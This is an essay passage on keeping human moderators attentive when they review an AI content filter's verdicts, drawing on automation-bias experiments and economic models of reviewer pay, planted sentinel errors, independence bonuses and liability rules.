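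A weaker filter can keep moderators alert only if they notice that it is weaker. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how people respond to an AI's record. Each of 577 American adults watched an AI attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them, a number assigned at random. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams, earning 50 cents each time it succeeded.

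The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Participants evidently noticed the number of failures but reacted weakly to it. If the AI's success rate had carried over to the new diagrams, the chance to use it would have been worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents compared with the six-cent drop in bids. Participants had to write their own instructions for the AI, which may have made the comparison less clear. The experiment measured willingness to use an AI, and people who are less willing to use one do not necessarily check it more closely.

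An experiment closer to moderation found no response at all. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each person saw ten tables and marked each AI figure as correct or incorrect. The first three figures were randomly chosen to be either all correct or all incorrect. Four of the remaining seven were incorrect for everyone.

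People who started with three wrong figures caught no more of the later errors than people who started with three right ones, and the two groups did not differ in overall accuracy. With so many participants, the experiment should have detected even a fairly small effect. One possible reason is that anyone who overlooked the early errors had no reason to trust the AI less. In the airport experiments where a burst of common targets did help, screeners learned after each bag whether they had been right. A platform that let its filter make more mistakes would rely on moderators to discover those mistakes themselves.

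In this experiment, how often people caught an error depended heavily on its kind. They caught 82% of mistyped figures, such as those with two digits confused, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. They spent about 55 seconds on each figure, whether it was right or wrong, so more time would not necessarily have helped. Moderators might likewise notice that a flag on an obviously harmless holiday photo is wrong, but approve a flag based on a misreading of the satire policy.

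Beck and colleagues also asked half of the participants to enter the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. This extra work made people accept more of the wrong figures, but they also rejected fewer of the right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66% for the other half, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for the participants' characteristics.

People might also try less hard before the advice arrives, because they expect the AI to do the work. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 people judged medical images in one session without AI and in another where they recorded a first answer before seeing the AI's. They were right 60.4% of the time without AI, and their first answers in the other session were equally accurate. There was therefore no sign that they tried less hard, although people who must commit to an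 answer first may try harder than people who can wait for the AI's. Asking moderators to decide before they see a filter's verdict may therefore preserve their effort without any change to the filter.

### Checking in the right places

More checking helps most when people check the cases where the AI is wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of showing a language model's uncertainty. People who saw no uncertainty, or saw it marked word by word, did not check wrong answers significantly more often than right ones. People who saw uncertainty shown for the answer as a whole reported searching the internet in 51% of cases where the AI was wrong and 40% where it was right, so they checked more selectively without any drop in the AI's accuracy.

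Errors are harder to find when people supervise an AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps. In Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues' *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. Its code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed a visible test, and sometimes contained a defect that the tests did not catch. Participants readily identified the faulty code when a test failed, but they often missed the hidden defects and were highly confident that nothing was wrong.

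The researchers recorded gaze, heart rate and every click, and found that activity was a poor guide to whether people were checking properly. Some participants ran general checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others found evidence of it but misread it. In earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, one said she became "mindless" once she knew an agent was doing a good job. The experiment varied the kind of result from task to task but not the agent's overall reliability, so it does not show whether a less reliable agent would have kept people more alert.

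Helping people find errors faster may not improve their decisions either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, published in 2026, reports three user studies in which people checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. A new display showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident in their decisions, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

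### More corrections, worse decisions

Medical experiments usually fix an AI's error rate and compare how clinicians perform when it is right and when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Every radiologist saw the same number of errors, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have been more careful with a less accurate AI.

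People can look carefully and still follow wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors categorised breast images and then chose what to do for the patient. When trainees categorised an image correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to match the estimate in 19.4% of cases. A moderator may similarly recognise that a post is a joke but remove it because the filter rated it dangerous.

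*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* is one of the few studies that directly compare how often reviewers correct errors with how good the final decisions are. Screening programmes often have two people read each mammogram. The study compared cases where the first reader was an AI with cases where it was a person. The AI found as many cancers as the human first readers but raised more false alarms.

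When the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching a correct final decision if that opinion had come from the AI rather than a person. They also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly pointed out. Final accuracy was 80.8% with the AI as first reader and 85.0% with a person, because the second readers' extra corrections did not make up for the AI's extra false alarms. A higher threshold for the AI might have closed the gap, and the set of mammograms contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does. Still, a platform that judged its reviewers only by the share of errors they caught would have chosen the AI as first reader, even though the final decisions were less accurate.

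## Paying reviewers to stay attentive, 2025 and 2026

A platform could encourage moderators to check its filter more carefully by paying them for each correct decision. This incentive weakens as the filter becomes more accurate, because moderators can earn more of the reward by agreeing with the filter and gain less by reading the content themselves.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who study operations at the Wharton School, named this problem in a 2025 paper, *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox*. Qichuan Yin, Ziwei Su and Shuangning Li generalised it in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, and a simple case of their model shows how it works. An AI is wrong with probability p. A reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which costs her e²/2, and if the AI is wrong she corrects it with probability e. She earns R for each correct final decision, so her expected payoff per item is

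R × [1 − p(1 − e)] − e²/2.

A little more effort raises the reviewer's expected reward in proportion to R × p, and the burden of that extra effort rises in proportion to e. She therefore stops adding effort at e = R × p. To get an effort of 0.5, the platform has to pay her 0.5/p for each correct decision.

| AI's error rate | Reward per correct decision | Errors corrected per 1,000 items | Pay per corrected error |
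|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 50 | 95 |
| 1% | 50 | 5 | 9,950 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 0.5 | about 1 million |

Suppose checking a post fully takes half a minute and the moderator values the effort at 15 cents. One unit in the table is then worth 30 cents. If the filter is wrong 1% of the time, a moderator who reviews 400 posts a day would earn nearly $6,000 a day, almost all of it for decisions the filter had already got right.

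### Why a firm might choose the worse AI

Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of Bastani and Cachon's work, lists three ways a firm might respond. The firm could delay or limit its use of advanced AI, let the AI work alone and accept the occasional failure, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

The last option can make sense if mistakes are expensive. Suppose each wrong final decision costs the firm 1,000, in the same units as before. The table shows the cheapest choice at each error rate if the firm can either pay for correct decisions or do without a reviewer.

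| AI's error rate | Cheapest choice | Cost per item, including mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Pay for full effort | 10 |
| 3% | AI alone | 30 |
| 1% | AI alone | 10 |
| 0.1% | AI alone | 1 |

The AI that is wrong 3% of the time costs the firm three times as much as the one that is wrong 10% of the time. The firm can't afford to pay a reviewer to stay attentive when errors are that rare, but the AI still makes too many errors to work without one.

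The example makes the low-quality AI look better than it is, however, because it assumes that a person who makes a full effort is always right. On that assumption, the firm could pay someone 1 per item to do the whole job without AI, which would be cheaper than using any AI in the table except the last. Dell'Acqua's model of recruiters has the same weakness.

Bastani and Cachon also find that firms benefit from an AI whose weak spots are predictable. Suppose two filters are each wrong on 1% of posts. One makes its mistakes anywhere, while the other makes all of them in a recognisable tenth of the posts, such as those that use slang, and is wrong on 10% of that group. With the second filter, the platform can pay a reward of 5 for correct decisions on that tenth and let the filter handle the rest. The platform then corrects as many errors as it would with the first filter, for about a hundredth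 of the pay. Improving a filter on most posts while leaving its weaknesses easy to recognise would therefore be much better than making it worse everywhere.

In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon also recommends making inspection faster or easier. In the simple model, halving the effort inspection takes halves the reward the platform needs to offer, but each tenfold drop in the error rate multiplies that reward by ten.

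Spending less effort on each item is not necessarily a loss if people use the time they save to do more. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models workers who divide their limited capacity among projects. A more capable AI raises the workers' and AI's combined output if the workers judge its ability correctly. If they overrate it, they may cut their effort so much that output falls as the AI improves over some range. If they underrate it, output still rises, but more slowly. If a platform's moderators trust its filter too much, telling them how often it is wrong would address the problem without sacrificing the filter's accuracy.

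### Spot checks, gold questions and pooled bonuses

Yin and colleagues prove that the rising cost is not peculiar to this example. Suppose that pay rises in a straight line with the number of correct decisions, and that reviewers are indifferent to risk. The expected pay needed to sustain a given effort is then at least

C/p,

where C depends on the effort. Each time the AI's error rate falls by a factor of ten, this minimum rises by a factor of ten.

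Random spot checks let the platform verify fewer decisions, but they do not reduce what it pays reviewers overall. If it checks one decision in 20, it has to offer 20 times as much for each correct decision it checks. At an error rate of 1%, that payment rises from 50 to 1,000.

Crowdsourcing companies often mix gold questions, which have known answers, into ordinary work. They use the results to screen workers, weight their answers, and set bonuses and penalties. This makes sense when workers have to find the answers themselves. But if an AI suggests an answer to every question, its suggestions will usually be right on the gold questions too. With one gold question in every 20 items and an AI that is wrong 1% of the time, only one item in 2,000 is a gold question with a wrong suggestion. On all the other gold questions, someone who copies the AI scores as well as someone who reads carefully.

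A platform that doesn't know the right answers could instead compare reviewers with each other. Bohren and Kravitz (2013), in *Incentives for Spot Market Labor When Output is Unverifiable*, proposed monitoring workers by giving some tasks to more than one of them. This too becomes less useful when everyone sees the same AI verdict, because two moderators who accept it without reading the content will always agree.

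Yin and colleagues then consider any pay rule that depends only on which decisions were correct and never pays less for more correct ones. They conclude that expected pay must still grow without limit as the AI improves. For reviewers who are indifferent to risk, the minimum expected pay grows in proportion to log(1/p), where p is the AI's error rate, so a tenfold drop in the error rate raises it by a fixed amount rather than tenfold.

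The proof of this second result requires a single pay rule to work at every error rate. A platform that knows its filter's error rate can avoid the rising cost by pooling decisions. At an error rate of 0.1%, for example, it could pay 824 if all 1,000 decisions in a batch were right, and nothing otherwise. The reviewer would then do best to choose an effort of 0.5, and the platform could expect to pay about 500 for the batch. Paying 500 for each correct decision instead would cost about 500,000 per batch. If the filter improved further, the platform could use longer batches.

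Pooling has a different problem because the platform must find out whether all 1,000 decisions were right. If it pays someone else to review every post carefully, it hardly needs the first reviewer. She would also lose the bonus 39% of the time even if she put in exactly the effort the platform wanted, and one post with a debatable answer could cost her the whole bonus.

Fines would also be cheaper than rewards. At an error rate of 1%, fining the reviewer 50 for each wrong decision motivates her as strongly as paying her 50 for each right one, and she would pay only 0.25 in fines per item on average. But on the earlier figures, a fine of 50 is $15 for a single post that takes half a minute to check. Yin and colleagues rule out negative pay in their model, which seems realistic for moderators.

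### Paying for planted mistakes

Yin and colleagues' own solution is to pay reviewers for catching mistakes that the platform plants. In sentinel auditing, the platform picks a random share ρ of items, for which it already knows the right answers, and shows the reviewer a wrong AI verdict. She gets a bonus b for each of these sentinels that she corrects. In the simple case, her expected payoff is

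ρ × b × e − e²/2,

and her best effort is e = ρ × b. If 5% of items are sentinels and the bonus is 10, she chooses an effort of 0.5, and the platform pays an average of 0.25 per item. The AI's own error rate does not appear in the formula. A moderator who reviews 400 posts a day would see about 20 sentinels, catch ten of them and earn $30 in bonuses.

This removes the reason to prefer the worse AI in the earlier example. When a wrong decision costs 1,000, the firm could get full effort from reviewers for about 1 per item, plus the cost of preparing the sentinels, whether its AI was wrong 10% or 3% of the time.

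Sentinel auditing lets a platform afford to keep reviewers attentive, but doing so may still not be worth the money. If the filter is wrong 10% of the time, a platform with 5% sentinels and a bonus of 10 pays about 5 in bonuses for each of the filter's own errors that the reviewer corrects. It pays about 53 if the error rate is 1%, and 526 if it is 0.1%. At the lowest rate, the reviewer reads about 2,000 ordinary posts for every correction. A platform might accept that for death threats but not for mild spam.

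The platform could get the same effort at the same expected cost by using fewer sentinels and a larger bonus, such as 1% sentinels and a bonus of 50. This would waste less reviewing time, but the moderator's earnings would depend more on luck. The experiments on rare targets also suggest she would be more likely to miss the sentinels, an effect the model leaves out.

Yin and colleagues tested how much money the method could save when a researcher buys labels to estimate a statistic. One test used a Pew Research Center survey taken after the 2020 US election to estimate how many people approved of the candidates' post-election messages. An AI guessed each person's answer from demographic details. Sentinel auditing, combined with a rule for choosing which guesses to check, matched the precision of three other methods for about 80% less money. In a test with protein data, the saving was about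 70%.

These tests used a program in place of human reviewers. It corrected each AI error with the probability that the model predicted for the pay offered. The tests therefore show how much would be saved if workers behaved as the model assumes, but provide no evidence that they do.

### Sentinels in a moderator's queue

Reviewers in the model never overturn a correct verdict. A real moderator often has only two choices, so she could reverse every verdict without reading it and collect the bonus for every sentinel. In the example, this would earn her 0.5 per item with no effort, while honest reviewing earns 0.25 and requires effort equivalent to 0.125.

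A platform would notice a moderator who reversed everything, but might not notice one who reversed every verdict that looked doubtful. To discourage this, it could plant as many correct verdicts as wrong ones and subtract 10 from her bonuses for each correct one she reversed, so that reversing everything would earn her no bonus.

Sentinels also have to look like ordinary items. Yin and colleagues suggest making them by altering the AI's output or by reusing genuine mistakes that people have already corrected. They consider genuine mistakes harder to recognise as sentinels, but argue that altered outputs don't have to be perfect imitations as long as finding them takes the same careful reading.

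If reviewers can recognize some sentinels, their effort on the other items depends on how likely they think those items are to be sentinels. Suppose that half of the sentinels are recognizable, perhaps by an old date, and the moderator catches all of those. Only about 2.6% of the remaining posts are sentinels, so her effort on them drops from 0.5 to 0.26. Her score on sentinels rises from 50% to 63%, while the share of the filter's real errors she catches falls by almost half. The platform would therefore pay her more even though she had become less attentive. Airports run a similar risk when they test screeners with fictional weapons that look artificial.

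The timing must be unpredictable too. If a platform put exactly one sentinel in every 20 posts, a moderator who had found it could relax until the next 20 began. Yin and colleagues avoid this by deciding at random, separately for each item, whether to make it a sentinel.

A collection of past mistakes includes only those that somebody noticed. If moderators often misunderstand the policy on satire, few mistakes about satire will enter the collection, and the bonuses will reward attention to other things.

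Moderators may also respond less to money than the model assumes, or may not believe what the platform tells them about the number of sentinels. In one simulation by Yin and colleagues, workers responded between a quarter and three quarters as strongly as expected, which would mean an effort between 0.125 and 0.375 in the example above. Their method still did better than the alternatives, but the weaker response was also an assumption.

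The false verdicts must not affect real users. A researcher who collects labels can discard the answers to sentinels, but a false verdict on a live post could get the post removed. If a platform put false verdicts on 5% of live posts, a moderator with an effort of 0.5 would leave about 25 wrong decisions per 1,000 posts. If the filter was wrong 1% of the time, she would correct about five of its own errors. The platform should therefore use copies of old posts, or correct her answers on sentinels before they take effect.

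Moderators need skill as well as effort, and they may lose skill if the filter rarely gives them a mistake to learn from. *The Institutional Window* (2026) gives a formula for the share of cases that people have to work on to keep their skill constant:

γ / (φ × p + γ),

where p is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn from its failures and γ is how fast unused skill fades. If φ is 1 and γ is 0.01, people have to work on 9% of cases when the AI fails 10% of the time, 50% when it fails 1% of the time and 91% when it fails 0.1% of the time.

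These large differences depend on the assumption that people learn nothing from checking a correct answer. If they learn a tenth as much from a correct answer as from a failure, the three figures become 5%, 8% and 9%. The required share still rises as the AI improves, but too little to justify using a worse AI. Sentinels would give moderators more failures to learn from, if the platform told them which ones they had missed.

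### A bonus for deciding without the AI

Another approach is to reward people for solving a task themselves. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, begin with someone who can either accept an AI's answer or work out her own. She gains γ if the final answer is right, loses β if it is wrong, and spends effort worth λ if she solves the task herself. (Here γ is a reward, not the rate at which skill fades.) She will accept the AI's answer if

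P(AI right) ≥ P(she is right) − λ/(γ + β).

If a reviewer would be right 80% of the time on her own, her effort costs her 1 penny, and 6 pence depend on the answer, she accepts any answer she is given that is at least 63% likely to be right. When that likelihood is below 80%, she knows her own answer would be better, but the improvement isn't worth the effort. A bonus for solving the task correctly herself would remove this bias if it equalled her effort cost divided by her chance of being right, which is 1.25 pence here.

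To test such bonuses, Holstein and colleagues recruited 180 Americans online to classify distorted photographs into 16 categories. Participants had five minutes for up to 30 images. They saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence, then accepted the suggestion or chose a category themselves. One group earned 6 pence for each right answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 pence if they had solved the image themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus 6 pence for solving an image themselves when the AI's confidence was low. Participants in each group could earn at most £1.80.

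| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Answers that were right | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right on images where people tend to beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Solved the image but gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

The bonuses clearly made people less likely to accept the AI's answer, but the evidence that they affected accuracy is weak. Holstein and colleagues report that the targeted bonus raised accuracy by one percentage point, with a t-statistic of 5.0. But they also report an effect size of 0.09 standard deviations, which would give a t-statistic of only about 0.5 with 60 people in each group. Their weighting of the data may have made the sample look much larger than it was. For the same reason, even the gain of more than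 seven points on images where people tend to beat the AI could be due to chance.

People with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly and reported more mental effort. They gave about 15.4 right answers each (the number of images multiplied by the accuracy), compared with 16.3 for people without a bonus and 17.0 for people with a bonus on every image. A platform with a long queue might prefer to pay no bonus or a bonus on every image.

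Holstein and colleagues interpret the last row of the table as a sign that participants gamed the bonus. Some admitted that they had chosen to "solve" an image on which they agreed with the AI, just to collect the money. But the AI is often right, so people who honestly solve more images will also match it more often, and the figures probably overstate the gaming.

These bonuses do not have to grow as the AI improves, because they reward moderators for working independently as well as for being right. Telling independent work from copying is difficult, however. A platform could hide the filter's verdict until the moderator had decided, but she could still guess it if nearly every post in the queue broke the rules.

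The targeted bonus also does nothing about the AI's confident mistakes, since it pays people only when the AI is unsure, and selective automation already sends them those cases. Sentinels can include confident mistakes, so they could reward attention to errors that a confidence-based bonus doesn't cover.

### Rewarding the act of checking

Workers may also hand over whole tasks to AI, which can harm an employer even when no bonuses are paid. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who can do a task by hand, let an AI do it unchecked, or let the AI do it and check the result. She weighs the effort against her own stakes in the outcome, which are usually lower than her employer's.

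In their main example, the worker is right 75% of the time when she works by hand. Success is worth 8 to her and 14 to her employer, while failure costs her 6 and her employer 12. The employer also bears 30% of the cost of her effort. Suppose that working by hand costs her 2, and that she spots too few of the AI's mistakes for checking to be worthwhile. She works by hand until the AI is right about 61% of the time, then suddenly hands all the work to it. The employer's payoff drops from 6.9 to 3.8 and recovers only when the AI is right about 73% of the time.

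Here too, a better AI makes the employer worse off, but only if it is still less accurate than the worker. If the AI is more accurate, the employer does better when the worker hands over the task, even if she doesn't check its work, than when she does the task by hand. The example is therefore a warning about using a mediocre filter, and gives no reason to weaken one that already outperforms moderators.

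Huang and colleagues propose rewarding workers directly for the effort of checking, if the employer can observe it. In their model, this leads more workers to check the AI's output and reduces the number whose work is worth less with AI than without it. A platform could record whether a moderator opened the thread or played the whole video. But a moderator paid for opening threads can open them without reading, while a bonus for catching sentinels is harder to earn without reading.

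Huang and colleagues use the records of one radiologist to show how real data could supply the model's numbers. Working alone, the radiologist got every finding right in about 17 of 38 cases, at an average of 172.5 seconds per case. With AI, the radiologist did so in 15 cases, at an average of 116.8 seconds. The AI alone did so in 14. The drop in accuracy fits the model but amounts to only two cases, and Huang and colleagues do not present the exercise as a test of their theory.

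### Sharing liability with the AI's maker

The law can also change what people gain from checking, by deciding who pays when a person and an AI cause harm. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models a company that chooses how accurate to make its AI and sells it to a user. The AI sometimes recommends a risky action, which harms a third party if the recommendation is wrong. The user can make an effort to find out whether the action would bring any benefit, and she avoids it if it would not.

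If the user knows how accurate the AI is, making her fully liable for harm gives the best result. She makes less effort as the AI improves, which is also best for society because the risk she is guarding against is smaller. A fall in attentiveness becomes a problem when the user overrates the AI or doesn't bear the full cost of the harm.

With an effort cost of e²/2, a fully liable user chooses

e = (1 − believed accuracy) × (1 − v) × harm,

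where v is the chance that the action would bring a benefit if the AI were right. Suppose that v is 0.5, the harm is 20 and the AI is 95% accurate. If she knows this, she chooses an effort of 0.5. If she believes it is 98% accurate, she chooses 0.2, and if the AI's maker also bears half of the liability, her effort falls to 0.1.

Sharing liability can still help, because it changes how accurate the maker chooses to make the AI. Some users overestimate how much safer each improvement makes them. The maker can charge them for this imagined safety, so it invests too much in accuracy. If it bears part of the liability, it makes the AI less accurate, which leads users to check more. Obidzinski and Oytana show that under some conditions this gain outweighs the direct loss of effort. If users underestimate this benefit, the maker invests too little, and sharing liability may make the AI either more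 or less accurate.

The user in this model is more like a platform that buys a filter from another company than like a moderator, who would not normally pay damages for a wrong decision. The platform would still have to pass the incentive on to its moderators through their pay, quotas or working conditions. The law on such cases is also unsettled. The European Union extended its Product Liability Directive to software in October 2024 but withdrew a proposed directive on liability for AI in February 2025.
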